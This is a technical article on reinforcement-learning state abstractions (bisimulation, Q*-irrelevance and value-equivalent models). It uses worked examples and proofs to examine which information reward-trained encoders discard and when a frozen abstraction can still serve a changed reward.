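# What reward-shaped state abstractions discard, and how they fail when the objective changes

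## How a reward function decides what an agent represents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The agent rarely chooses actions directly from raw input such as a camera image. It usually first reduces that input to a smaller internal description of the situation. In many systems the reward shapes this description, because training preserves the distinctions that help predict or earn reward and does nothing to preserve the others. Researchers call such a description a state abstraction, a function that maps each state of the world to something smaller and so treats some different states as the same. An abstraction that fits one reward well may fit another badly.

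Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, describe a robot in a room with a clock and two doors, A and B, either of which it can open. If the robot earns reward only for opening door A, an abstraction derived from that reward will include only door A, since neither the angle of door B nor the time affects the reward. This gives the robot less to learn without reducing its reward. But if its owner later wants door B open, the robot's abstraction will contain no information about that door.

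### The decision problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) defines it by five items: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities make up the environment's dynamics. They are separate from the reward, so either can change while the other stays the same. For example, door B works the same way whether or not the agent is rewarded for opening it.

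A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones given less weight: $R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2 R_3+\dots$ If opening door A gives a reward of 1, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot needs three actions to open the door, the return is $0.9^2$, or 0.81. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. A Q-value is the expected return if the agent takes a given action now and follows the policy afterwards. The optimal Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$, assumes the best possible behaviour after the first action. An agent that had $Q^*$ for its task would need nothing else to act well in it, since it could always pick the action with the highest Q-value.

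When the state is an image, nobody can write down the abstraction by hand, so a neural network has to learn it. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, call this network the encoder, $\phi$, and its output $z=\phi(s)$ the latent state. A latent world model then predicts the reward and the next latent state from $z$ and an action, so the agent can plan without generating more images. But an encoder that mapped every image to the same constant would make the next latent state perfectly predictable, as Ni and colleagues point out, while making it useless. In this kind of model, the reward, or the value computed from it, has to make the encoder distinguish between situations.

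### Five conditions for merging states

In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the abstractions that earlier researchers had proposed into five types. Each type sets a condition that two states must meet before an abstraction may put them in the same group. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe in a phrase what each one preserves, and *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formulas. From finest to coarsest:

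| Abstraction | Two states may share a group only if they agree on |
|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance (bisimulation) | the reward of every action, and the probability that it leads into each group |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | the Q-value of every action under every policy |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | the optimal Q-value of every action |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | the best action and its value |
| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | the best action |

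Li, Walsh and Littman proved that any abstraction of one type also belongs to every type below it in the table. The step from $Q^*$ to $a^*$ shows why. Two states with the same optimal Q-value for every action must share a best action and its value, but states that share these may still differ in the Q-values of suboptimal actions. Each type therefore permits all the mergers that the type above it permits, and some more, and each merger discards the information that distinguished the merged states.

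Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world whose states consist of a position (X and Y), a Color and a Counter. One action raises the Color, with a penalty that grows with the Color's current value, and another raises the Counter, with a fixed penalty of 1. Neither action is worth taking. The $Q^*$ abstraction retains X, Y and Color, because the penalty for raising the Color depends on its current value. The $a^*$ abstraction retains only X and Y, and the $\pi^*$ abstraction only X. If Color and Counter can each take $d$ values, the number of states grows as $d^2$ with no abstraction and as $d$ with the $Q^*$ abstraction, but does not grow with the other two.

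Planning with the coarsest type, X alone, yields a policy that is suboptimal in the full grid even on the original reward. Walsh and colleagues report the general result that the first four types always preserve an optimal policy, while the last sometimes does not. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates $Q^*$ from experience, converges with the first three types, but with the $a^*$ type it may fail to converge unless the agent's behaviour stays fixed while it learns.

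If the reward changes, though, the important variable is the Counter. No reward depends on it, directly or indirectly, and all three abstractions in the experiment drop it. Bisimulation, the finest of the five, would also allow this, because two states that differ only in their Counter earn the same rewards and move between groups in the same way. Moving up the table therefore protects variables like Color, which affect the reward of some action in some state, but not variables that have no effect on reward.

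These conditions allow an encoder to merge states but do not require it to. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* defines each one as a one-way implication: if $\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)$, then the two states meet the condition. An encoder that merged no states would therefore satisfy all five. The hierarchy shows which information can be discarded without harming the original task, but not which of that information a particular trained network has discarded.

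### Bisimulation and its metric

Bisimulation deserves a closer look because so many learning methods aim at it. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (work that first appeared in 2004), call an equivalence relation $R$ on states a bisimulation relation when

$$s\,R\,s' \iff \forall a:\; r(s,a)=r(s',a)\ \text{ and }\ \forall C\in S/R:\; P(C\mid s,a)=P(C\mid s',a).$$

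Here $S/R$ is the set of groups the relation creates, and $P(C\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ into group $C$. Bisimulation is the largest relation with this property, meaning the one that merges the most states.

An algorithm by Givan, Dean and Greig avoids the apparent circularity of defining the groups in terms of themselves. It starts with all states in one group, splits that group wherever rewards differ, then keeps splitting wherever states differ in their chances of entering the new groups, until nothing more splits. The first split therefore comes from a difference in reward, and every later split follows from that one. Ferns and colleagues give an example with four states and one action. With no reward anywhere, all four states are bisimilar, whatever the transition probabilities. Once one state carries a positive reward, it forms its own group, and the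 others separate according to their chance of reaching it.

They separate on the slightest difference, however. If one state reaches the rewarding state with a probability of 0.50 and another with 0.51, bisimulation holds them apart as firmly as if the figures were 0 and 1. Transition probabilities usually come from experiments or estimates, so an exact test of this sort is too brittle to use. Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance. In the form that Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, use for the original metric, it reads

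$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big[\,\big|r(s,a)-r(s',a)\big|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big].$$

The first term compares immediate rewards. The second compares the two distributions over next states by their Wasserstein distance $W_d$, the minimum average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The metric $d$ therefore appears on both sides of the equation, but for $\gamma<1$ exactly one function satisfies it. Two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and the optimal values of any two states differ by at most the distance between them.

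This metric assigns distance zero to any two states of the room that differ only in the angle of door B, assuming door B never gets in the way of door A. For such a pair, the reward term is zero for every action, and whatever the robot does, the two next states again differ at most in door B. If $D$ is the largest distance between any such pair, then $D\le\gamma D$, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, $D$ must be zero. This holds even though the robot can open door B, and no matter how conspicuous the door is in the camera image.

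The maximum over actions makes the metric expensive to compute. It is also overly pessimistic, as Zurek and colleagues put it, when the aim is to evaluate or improve one particular policy. Deep-learning methods therefore tend to use an on-policy version that Pablo Samuel Castro introduced in 2020, which averages over the actions that a policy $\pi$ takes:

$$d^\pi(s,s')=|r_\pi(s)-r_\pi(s')|+\gamma\,W_{d^\pi}(P^\pi_s,P^\pi_{s'}).$$

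If two states differ only in the result of an action that the policy never takes, the original metric separates them, but the on-policy version can put them at distance zero. An encoder trained on the on-policy metric can therefore lose information relevant to the original reward when that information matters only through courses of action the policy avoids.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the on-policy metric into a training signal for image encoders, under the name Deep Bisimulation for Control. Their method draws pairs of past observations and adjusts the encoder to reduce

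$$J(\phi)=\Big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid\bar z_i,a_i),\hat P(\cdot\mid\bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2.$$

The distance between two latent states should equal the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next latent states. The learned dynamics model $\hat P$ outputs Gaussian distributions, for which the $W_2$ distance has a simple formula. The bars mark values that the update treats as fixed. Training alternates between the policy, the encoder and the dynamics model.

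### Training by reward and training by reconstruction

The main alternative is to train the network to reconstruct its input. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the image from the latent state, and training penalises every difference from the original, including errors in the clouds and buildings as well as the road. Zhang and colleagues object that most of the content in outdoor images is irrelevant to the task, and that a representation that has to carry all of it can distract the learner. They add that reconstruction does not guarantee that the representation captures what a control task needs.

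In their experiments on simulated robots, a reconstruction-based method called SLAC generally did best against plain backgrounds. When natural videos played behind the robot, the bisimulation encoder, which has no decoder, did substantially better than its rivals. In a simulated highway drive, it covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent trained directly from pixels and 107 for DeepMDP, another method with a latent dynamics model, although its crashes were harder than DeepMDP's. The method is designed to discard information, and this often works for the reward it was trained on.

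Ni and colleagues put the training signals in order. An encoder from which one can predict the next observation and the reward also supports prediction of the next latent state, and an encoder that supports prediction of the reward and the next latent state also supports the optimal Q-values. Neither implication runs backwards. An agent that learns only a value function, with the encoder trained along the way, has a guarantee at the $Q^*$ level and no higher. Adding the prediction of the next latent state lifts it to the level of bisimulation, even without a separate reward model, because the reward is recoverable by subtraction:

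$$R(z,a)=Q(z,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\max_{a'}Q(z',a')\big].$$

Value-equivalent models must produce correct value updates only for a chosen set of policies and value functions. Reward-predictive abstractions must predict the expected rewards from any sequence of actions.

The signals also differ in what they penalise an encoder for. A value loss penalises merging states whose values differ but doesn't penalise surplus detail, so door B could remain in the latent state of a value-trained network. The bisimulation loss does penalise such detail. If two images differ only in door B, any distance between their latent states adds to the error. Reconstruction penalises merging images that look different. Encoders trained on the bisimulation metric should therefore be expected to lose the most information, while how much encoders trained on value alone lose is an open question until it is measured.

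### Four kinds of reward change, and two kinds of reuse

A reward can change in several ways, and some cause more problems for an abstraction than others. In the driving experiment, for example, the reward is progress along the highway minus separately weighted penalties for collision force and steering.

The mildest change alters only the reward's weights, for example by making the collision penalty ten times larger. An encoder trained on the old reward may not work for the new one, even though both contain the same terms, because the definitions above compare total reward. A total of 10 can come from 12 units of progress minus a penalty of 2, or from 10 units of progress and no collision. Bisimulation merges two such states if their totals match for every action and they lead to matching groups, but the new weights would give them different rewards.

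A larger change makes the reward a different function of the same variables, such as rewarding the car for holding a steady speed instead of for covering distance. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has learned to walk and must now run. Both rewards depend on forward velocity and the factors that contribute to it.

Zhang and colleagues expect the walking representation to fail when the new task is picking up objects, because objects on the floor did not affect the walking reward and so nothing trained the encoder to represent them. Switching the reward to door B is the same kind of change, since the new reward depends on a variable that did not affect the old one. Even abstractions built without any reward can have this problem. The method of Wang and colleagues keeps whatever the robot can control and whatever affects that control. This includes both doors but not the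 clock, so the method would fail on a reward for opening door A only at one o'clock.

Finally, the new reward may lie on states that the agent never visited, such as a room beyond a door that it never went through. The latent state may well include the relevant variable, but the agent has no experience of those states, and a network's output for unfamiliar inputs can be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues trained dynamics models that predict each variable from all the others. When they tested the models on states outside the training data, prediction accuracy fell by 60 to 90 per cent in some of the more complex environments. They did not test a new reward, but an agent that used such a model to plan for one would rely on the same faulty predictions.

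The dynamics stay the same in all four cases. The harm also depends on what the designer allows to change afterwards. In frozen transfer, the encoder or world model stays fixed and only the parts on top of it learn the new task. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder on walking, then trained new policies for standing and running on its fixed output. If the encoder merges two states, so that $\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)$, every policy that takes the latent state as its input behaves identically in both, however long it trains and whatever reward it trains on.

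Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder as well. Khetarpal and colleagues describe transfer learning as generally having two phases, pre-training and then fine-tuning. Door B is still visible to the camera, so the encoder can learn to represent it again in the latent state, given enough experience in which door B affects the reward. This requires more data and may overwrite abilities the agent had before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It also makes success harder to interpret, because success after fine-tuning may come from what the encoder retained or from what it has since relearned, whereas success with a frozen encoder can come only from what it retained. Redirecting an agent, which means giving it a new objective while keeping its existing world model, is a form of frozen transfer, so the same limit applies.

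## Proofs about which new rewards an abstraction can still serve

A frozen encoder can merge two states without harm if the new reward never requires different behaviour in them. For a bisimulation, a simple condition on the new reward ensures that every merger is harmless.

### The reuse condition

Let $\phi$ group states by a bisimulation for the old reward $r$. The same grouping is also a bisimulation for a new reward $r'$ if $r'$ is constant within every group:

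$$\phi(s)=\phi(t)\ \Rightarrow\ r'(s,a)=r'(t,a)\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The condition on $r'$ is the reward requirement of a bisimulation. The transition requirement depends on the dynamics and the grouping but not the reward, so if it held under $r$, it still holds under $r'$.

An agent that sees only the groups can then act optimally for the new reward. One way to compute the optimal Q-values is to start with a value of zero everywhere and update repeatedly:

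$$Q_{n+1}(s,a)=r'(s,a)+\gamma\sum_C P(C\mid s,a)\,V_n(C),$$

where $V_n(C)$ is the highest Q-value in group $C$ after $n$ rounds. If the members of each group agree after $n$ rounds, every term on the right is the same for all of them, so they agree after the next round too. They agree at the start, and therefore also in the limit, which is $Q^*$ for the new reward. So the same action is best for every member of a group.

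This allows quite drastic changes to the reward. In the room with two doors and a clock, suppose each door has 10 positions, the clock shows 12 hours and the robot moves a door one position at a time. Ignoring the robot's location, the room has 1,200 states. A bisimulation for the door A reward needs only 10 groups, one for each position of door A. The owner can attach any new reward to each of those positions, including a penalty for a position that used to earn a reward, and the old abstraction will still support an optimal policy. It will not support one if the new reward is for moving door B to a chosen position.

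The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A bonus that depended only on the hour would vary within groups, but it would not change which action is best, because the robot cannot influence the clock.

Wolfe and Barto (2006), in *Decision Tree Methods for Finding Reusable MDP Homomorphisms*, used the same idea to design abstractions for reuse. The designer first chooses an output function $y$, such as a robot's current location, and the algorithm builds an abstraction that preserves $y$ and the transitions needed to predict it. That one abstraction then serves every reward that is a function of $y$, such as a reward for reaching any given location. (A homomorphism, in their sense, is slightly more general than a bisimulation because it may also relabel the actions.)

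Their first test used a 10-bit counter with two noisy actions, add 1 and subtract 1. The output was the third and fourth lowest bits, and each of ten successive tasks rewarded a particular setting of those two bits. Carries only pass from lower bits to higher ones, so the four lowest bits are enough to predict the output, which makes 16 abstract states instead of 1,024. The algorithm found those 16 states in 99 of 100 runs, and in the other run the abstraction grew to 80 states. Wolfe and Barto explain that including an unnecessary bit enlarges the abstraction further because the algorithm then tries to predict that bit too, which brings in the bits below it. UTree, a value-based method that built a new abstraction for each task, reached similar peak performance with four or five fewer states. The reusable abstraction was therefore a little larger than any single task required, but after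 the first three or four tasks the agent could reuse it unchanged.

### When the new reward varies within groups

Few new rewards will be perfectly constant within the old groups. Suppose that, for any one action, $r'$ varies by at most $\delta$ within a group. The best policy on the groups then loses at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best policy on the full state, whichever state the agent starts from.

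To prove this, replace $r'$ by a smoothed reward $\bar r$ that gives every member of a group the midpoint between the group's highest and lowest reward for that action. No reward moves by more than $\delta/2$. Over a whole run, the discounted differences add up to at most $\tfrac{\delta}{2}(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\tfrac{\delta}{2(1-\gamma)}$, so no policy's value changes by more than that. The smoothed reward meets the reuse condition, so some policy $\bar\pi$ that sees only the groups is optimal for it. This gives

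$$V^*_{r'}(s)\ \le\ V^*_{\bar r}(s)+\tfrac{\delta}{2(1-\gamma)}\ =\ V^{\bar\pi}_{\bar r}(s)+\tfrac{\delta}{2(1-\gamma)}\ \le\ V^{\bar\pi}_{r'}(s)+\tfrac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound cannot be improved for a policy that always takes the same action within a group. Suppose a group contains two states that the old reward did not distinguish, and the agent can never leave either one. The new reward gives 1 per step for action $a$ in the first state and for action $b$ in the second, and 0 otherwise. The policy must choose $a$ in both states or $b$ in both, so it gets no reward in one of them, while the best policy gets $1/(1-\gamma)$. The loss in that state equals the bound, since $\delta$ is 1 here.

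The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99, the value Zhang and colleagues used in their robot experiments. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is also $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the guarantee limits the loss to $\delta$ times that maximum. This is useful when a new reward varies by a few hundredths within groups. If the reward depends entirely on a discarded variable, $\delta$ is 1 and the guarantee no longer rules out any possible loss.

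### Why value-based groupings lack this protection

Both proofs rely on the transition requirement, and bisimulation is the only one of the five types of abstraction that includes it. Wolfe and Barto state that value-based methods cannot be extended to a family of rewards in the way their own method can. This problem appears even in a very small world.

An episode starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. In $s_1$, going left leads to place A and going right leads to place B, while in $s_2$ the directions are reversed. There the agent presses button $a$ or $b$, and the episode ends. The old reward is 1 for pressing $a$ at A or $b$ at B, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, both directions are worth 0.9 from both starting states, because the agent can earn the full reward at either place. A $Q^*$ abstraction may therefore merge $s_1$ and $s_2$. It must keep A and B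 apart, since pressing $a$ is worth 1 at A and 0 at B. Bisimulation also keeps $s_1$ and $s_2$ apart, because going left from them leads to different groups.

Now let the new reward be 1 for pressing any button at A and 0 at B. This reward is constant within every group of the $Q^*$ abstraction, so $\delta$ is zero and a bisimulation would lose nothing. The best policy goes left from $s_1$ and right from $s_2$, earning 0.9 from either state. A policy that uses the $Q^*$ abstraction must go left with the same probability $p$ in both states, so it earns $0.9p$ from one and $0.9(1-p)$ from the other, which averages 0.45 for any $p$. The abstraction still distinguishes A from B, but it merges $s_1$ and $s_2$, which require different actions to reach A.

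Preserving the value of every policy, not just the optimal one, helps in this case, because a policy that always pressed $a$ would earn nothing at B, and its Q-values would separate $s_1$ from $s_2$. But the $Q^\pi$ type can also fail when outcomes are random. Suppose that from state $t_1$ the action "go" leads with equal probability to a state that pays 0 or one that pays 1, while from $t_2$ it leads to a state that pays 0.5. The other action, "leave", leads from either state to one that pays 0.25. The payments do not depend on what the agent does there, and the episode then ends. Every policy has the same Q-values in $t_1$ as in $t_2$, so the $Q^\pi$ type may merge them. Now suppose a new reward pays 1 in the state that used to pay 0.5, 0.5 in the state reached by "leave", and nothing elsewhere. The agent should leave from $t_1$ and go from $t_2$, which would earn 0.675 on average over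 the two starts, but any policy on the merged state averages 0.45. Since every abstraction of the $Q^\pi$ type also belongs to the three coarser types, this example rules out the guarantee for all four.

Approximate bisimulations have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues prove that merging states within a small bisimulation distance $\epsilon$ changes the optimal values by at most $2\epsilon/((1-\gamma)(1-c))$, where $c$ is the weight their version of the metric gives to future differences. This bound holds only for the old reward. Suppose that, in the example with $s_1$ and $s_2$, the old reward is 0.01 for any button at A and 0 at B. In the unweighted form of the metric, A and B are then 0.01 apart, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are $0.9\times0.01=0.009$ apart. An encoder that merges all states closer than 0.0095 merges $s_1$ with $s_2$ but keeps A apart from B. This lowers the return by 0.0045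 on average under the old reward. If the new reward is 1 at A, it lowers the return by 0.45, even though the new reward is constant within every group. The same action always leads from $s_1$ and $s_2$ to different places, but the old reward is so small that the metric still puts them close together.

### Rewards with the same causal ancestors

A designer who works with images usually cannot list the groups and check the new reward against them. Zhang and colleagues offer a condition that is easier to apply, based on the causal ancestors of the reward. These are the variables that influence present or future reward, directly or through other variables. If the reward depends on a robot's speed, which depends on its joint angles, then speed and joint angles are both ancestors.

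Their theorem is that when an encoder's latent distances equal the bisimulation distances, the latent state "encodes information about all the causal ancestors of the reward". They conclude that the representation will generalise to any new reward whose causal ancestors are a subset of the old reward's, and cite their reuse of the walking encoder as evidence. If this were right in general, a designer could tell whether an encoder would serve a new task from a causal diagram of the two tasks alone.

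The first part of the proof shows that changing a variable that is not an ancestor leaves the bisimulation distance at zero, as with door B. The second part shows that changing an ancestor can make the distance positive, because present or future reward can change. This does not show that the value of each ancestor can be recovered from the latent state, because changes in two ancestors might cancel out.

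They do so in a two-bit world that Zhang and colleagues do not discuss but that is small enough to solve by hand. The agent has three actions: stay, flip both bits, and flip the first bit. The old reward is 1 whenever the bits differ, so both bits are its ancestors. The new reward equals the first bit, which is its only ancestor because the bit's next value depends only on its current value and the action. The new reward's ancestors are therefore a subset of the old reward's, and the representation should transfer.

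| State | Old reward | New reward | Best return under the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The coarsest bisimulation for the old reward has two groups of states, one where the bits are equal and one where they differ. All states in a group earn the same old reward. The transition requirement also holds, because staying or flipping both bits keeps the agent in its group, and flipping the first bit moves it to the other. The abstraction therefore keeps only the bits' parity, which is whether they are equal or different.

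With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that sees both bits gets a return of 10 from a state whose first bit is 1, by staying there forever. From a state whose first bit is 0, it gets no reward on the first step while it flips the bit, so its return is $0.9\times10=9$. The average return over the four states is 9.5.

An agent that sees only parity averages exactly 5, whatever policy it follows. Two runs that start from different states of the same group, such as 00 and 11, have opposite first bits. The agent sees the same parity in both, so it chooses its actions with the same probabilities, and every action leaves the two first bits opposite. At each step, therefore, one run earns 1 and the other earns 0. Together they earn 10, an average of 5 each. Neither more training nor a memory of past parities and actions would change this. The bound $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ permits a loss of 10 here,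 since the new reward varies by 1 within each group. The actual average loss is 4.5.

The second part of the proof by Zhang and colleagues is correct even in this world. Flipping only the first bit changes the parity, and states of different parity are at a distance of 10. So the latent state contains information about the first bit, but only for someone who already knows the second. Someone who knows only the parity has a 50% chance of guessing the first bit correctly.

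The same thing happens with more ordinary rewards. Suppose a self-driving car earns reward for keeping a fixed gap behind the car in front, on a straight road that is the same everywhere. The positions of both cars are ancestors of the reward, because the gap is the difference between them. If both cars move forward by 100 metres, the gap and everything that can happen to it stay the same, so the coarsest bisimulation drops the car's location on the road. The abstraction therefore cannot serve a new reward for stopping at a particular exit, even though that reward depends on the car's position and speed, which are both ancestors of the old reward. In general, information about ancestors can disappear when the reward depends on a combination of variables, such as a sum or a difference, and the future of that combination does not depend on the separate values.

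The proof has a second gap. The theorem is about the on-policy distance, which the method trains on, but the proof takes the maximum over all actions. Suppose the robot could open door A by its handle or, more slowly, by a battery-powered keypad. The battery's charge is an ancestor of the reward, because it determines whether the keypad works. If the policy always uses the handle, two states that differ only in the charge have an on-policy distance of zero. The abstraction would then fail on a new reward for keeping the battery charged, even though the charge is an ancestor of the original reward.

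### When whole variables survive

The causal-ancestor condition does hold for an abstraction that keeps every ancestor as a separate, complete variable. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) prove in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* that keeping all the reward's ancestors and dropping every other variable gives a bisimulation. Any new reward that is a function of the kept variables is constant within each group, so the reuse condition applies and the abstraction serves that reward without loss.

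One example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle determine the reward at any moment. Predicting the return also requires both velocities, so the abstraction keeps all four variables. It would therefore serve a new reward for moving the cart slowly, even though the original reward did not depend on speed.

That proof shows that keeping all the ancestors gives a bisimulation, but the coarsest bisimulation need not keep them all. In the two-bit world, selecting whole variables gives four groups, though two are enough for the old reward. Yet the later paper on Deep Bisimulation for Control cites the result as showing that the groups of a bisimulation correspond to the set of ancestors. This holds only if the coarsest bisimulation separates every two states that differ in any ancestor. A walking robot may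 come close to meeting this condition, since a change in almost any joint affects its later speed, but that depends on the robot and the reward.

Keeping whole variables is also harder than training on the bisimulation metric, which pulls the representations of two states together whenever the states are equivalent for the old reward. The proof assumes that the variables are given, that none of them affects another within the same time step, and that each environment differs from the others by an intervention on a single variable. Even under these assumptions, one training environment may not be enough to find the smallest sufficient set of variables.

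An agent can sometimes recover lost information from the new rewards. In the two-bit world, the first reward it receives equals the first bit. If the policy remembers that reward and its actions since, it can work out the first bit at every later step, even though the encoder outputs only parity. The agent has to choose its first action without knowing the first bit. If it stays, it earns 10 when the first bit is 1. When the bit is 0, it earns nothing for two steps and then $0.81\times10=8.1$. The average is 9.05, close to the optimum of 9.5 and far above 5.

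The agent must be able to observe the new reward while it acts, and early enough to use it. With $s_1$ and $s_2$, memory does not help, because the reward comes after the only decision that matters and the next episode starts from a random state. A reward for door B that arrives only once the door is fully open would be an intermediate case. The robot might open the door by luck and learn from that, but until then it would have no reward to remember.

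### Training without any reward

If the reward is the same in every state, a bisimulation can merge all states into one group. Both requirements hold because all states earn the same reward and every action leads back into the group with probability 1. The four-state example from Ferns and colleagues is a special case of this. Such an abstraction is sure to serve only new rewards that depend on the action alone, since the same action is then best in every state.

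With no reward, this merger minimizes the Deep Bisimulation for Control objective. An encoder that maps every image to the same point has zero error, because all latent states are identical and so are all predicted next latent states.

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* that when rewards are rare, an agent that has not yet found one may merge all states, so its abstraction does not help it find the first. For example, if the reward lies behind ten successive choices between two moves, random behaviour reaches it about once in 1,000 attempts. Until the agent finds the reward, the abstraction cannot record which of the ten choices it has reached. They also cite an earlier proof that no method can learn the bisimulation metric from a reasonably small number of samples. Their own algorithm avoids the problem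 by learning what the agent can control, without using the reward.

The same merger can happen in part of a world that does contain rewards. Suppose the robot earns its only reward when it opens door A. Every later state earns zero and leads only to other states that earn zero, so the abstraction puts them all in one group, whichever side of the doorway the robot is on. The abstraction is very good for reaching door A, but it could not serve a new reward for going through the door and fetching something from the next room, because it does not distinguish between any of the states after the door opens.

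### Distances between tasks

Other work compares the tasks themselves. In *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, Castro and Precup (2010) used bisimulation-style metrics to measure how similar states in a small task are to states in a large one, and used those similarities to decide which actions to copy from the small task's policy. They found the standard metric too pessimistic for this purpose and proposed variants that transferred actions better.

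Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, put such comparisons on a firmer footing. For a state $s$ of one process and a state $s'$ of another, their distance is

$$d_{12}(s,s')=\max_a\Big[\,|r_1(s,a)-r_2(s',a)|+\gamma\,W_{d_{12}}\big(P_1(\cdot\mid s,a),P_2(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big].$$

They prove that the optimal values of the two states differ by at most this distance. They also bound the loss over a whole run when a policy from the first process is used in the second. They write that Castro and Precup's earlier guarantee covers only the optimal policy of the first process and reflects the effect of a single action. In tests on random processes with 20 states and 5 actions, the new bound always held, whereas an earlier empirical measure of task similarity sometimes fell below the true loss. As a by-product, they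 halve the bound that Zhang and colleagues gave for merging similar states under a single reward.

Suppose only the reward changes, and let $D$ be the largest difference between the old and new rewards for any state and action. The bound by Tao and colleagues on the loss from keeping the old optimal policy is then $2D/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $200D$ for a discount factor of 0.9. A direct argument gives a tighter bound. Changing the reward by at most $D$ changes the value of any policy by at most $D/(1-\gamma)$, and applying this to both the new and old optimal policies bounds the loss by $2D/(1-\gamma)$, or $20D$. The looser bound also covers changes in the dynamics.

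Both results are about keeping the old policy, whereas frozen transfer keeps the old abstraction and learns a new policy on it. The difference is greatest when the new reward is the negative of the old one. The old policy may then be the worst possible, and $D$ is large, but a policy relearned on a bisimulation loses nothing because the new reward is constant within the old groups.

A small $D$ guarantees that a bisimulation remains useful, but the guarantee for relearning with it is no stronger than the one for keeping the old policy. The old reward is constant within each group and the new reward differs from it by at most $D$, so the new reward varies by at most $2D$ within a group. With $\delta=2D$, the bound for relearning is again $2D/(1-\gamma)$. Moving the reward from door A to door B makes $D$ equal to 1 and the bound equal to 20, which is twice the highest return any policy could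 earn.

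## Proofs about models trained only to predict value

A bisimulation must model the transitions between groups correctly, and this protects it when the reward changes. A widely used family of world models drops that requirement. These models are allowed to predict the wrong next state, as long as the error doesn't affect the values the agent computes from the prediction.

### Value equivalence

Planning with a model largely consists of repeating one calculation. It starts from a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman operator then gives each state a new number, the expected immediate reward plus the discounted average of $v$ over the next states:

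$$\mathcal T_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

When repeated, this converges from any starting function to $v_\pi$, the policy's true value function. An agent that doesn't know $r$ and $p$ has to use learned versions, $\tilde r$ and $\tilde p$, which define their own operator, $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask only that the two operators agree where the agent will use them. The designer chooses a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$. A model is value equivalent to the environment if

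$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal V.$$

Each policy or function the designer includes adds a condition, so the class of acceptable models can only shrink or stay the same. The true model is always in this class. If $\Pi$ contains all policies and $\mathcal V$ all functions, the true model is the only member. If $\mathcal V$ contains only a constant function, any transitions are acceptable, because the function's average is the same under all of them.

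### Proper value equivalence

Most functions of the state are not the value function of any policy, so the agent may never need the model to be right about them. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore apply the operator infinitely many times. The starting function then makes no difference, and the condition reduces to

$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi,$$

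where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value of the policy inside the model. The original definition tests every policy on every function, but this one tests each policy only on its own value function.

Many wrong models can pass this test, even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. Grimm and colleagues sampled one for a grid world of four connected rooms and found many diagonal moves that are impossible in the real grid. The errors balanced out, so every policy still had its correct value. Planning in such a model is safe for the original reward, because if all policies have the same values in the model as in the environment, the best policy in one is also the best in the other. This guarantee holds as long as $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Leaving out even one can break the guarantee, because that one may be the only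 optimal policy.

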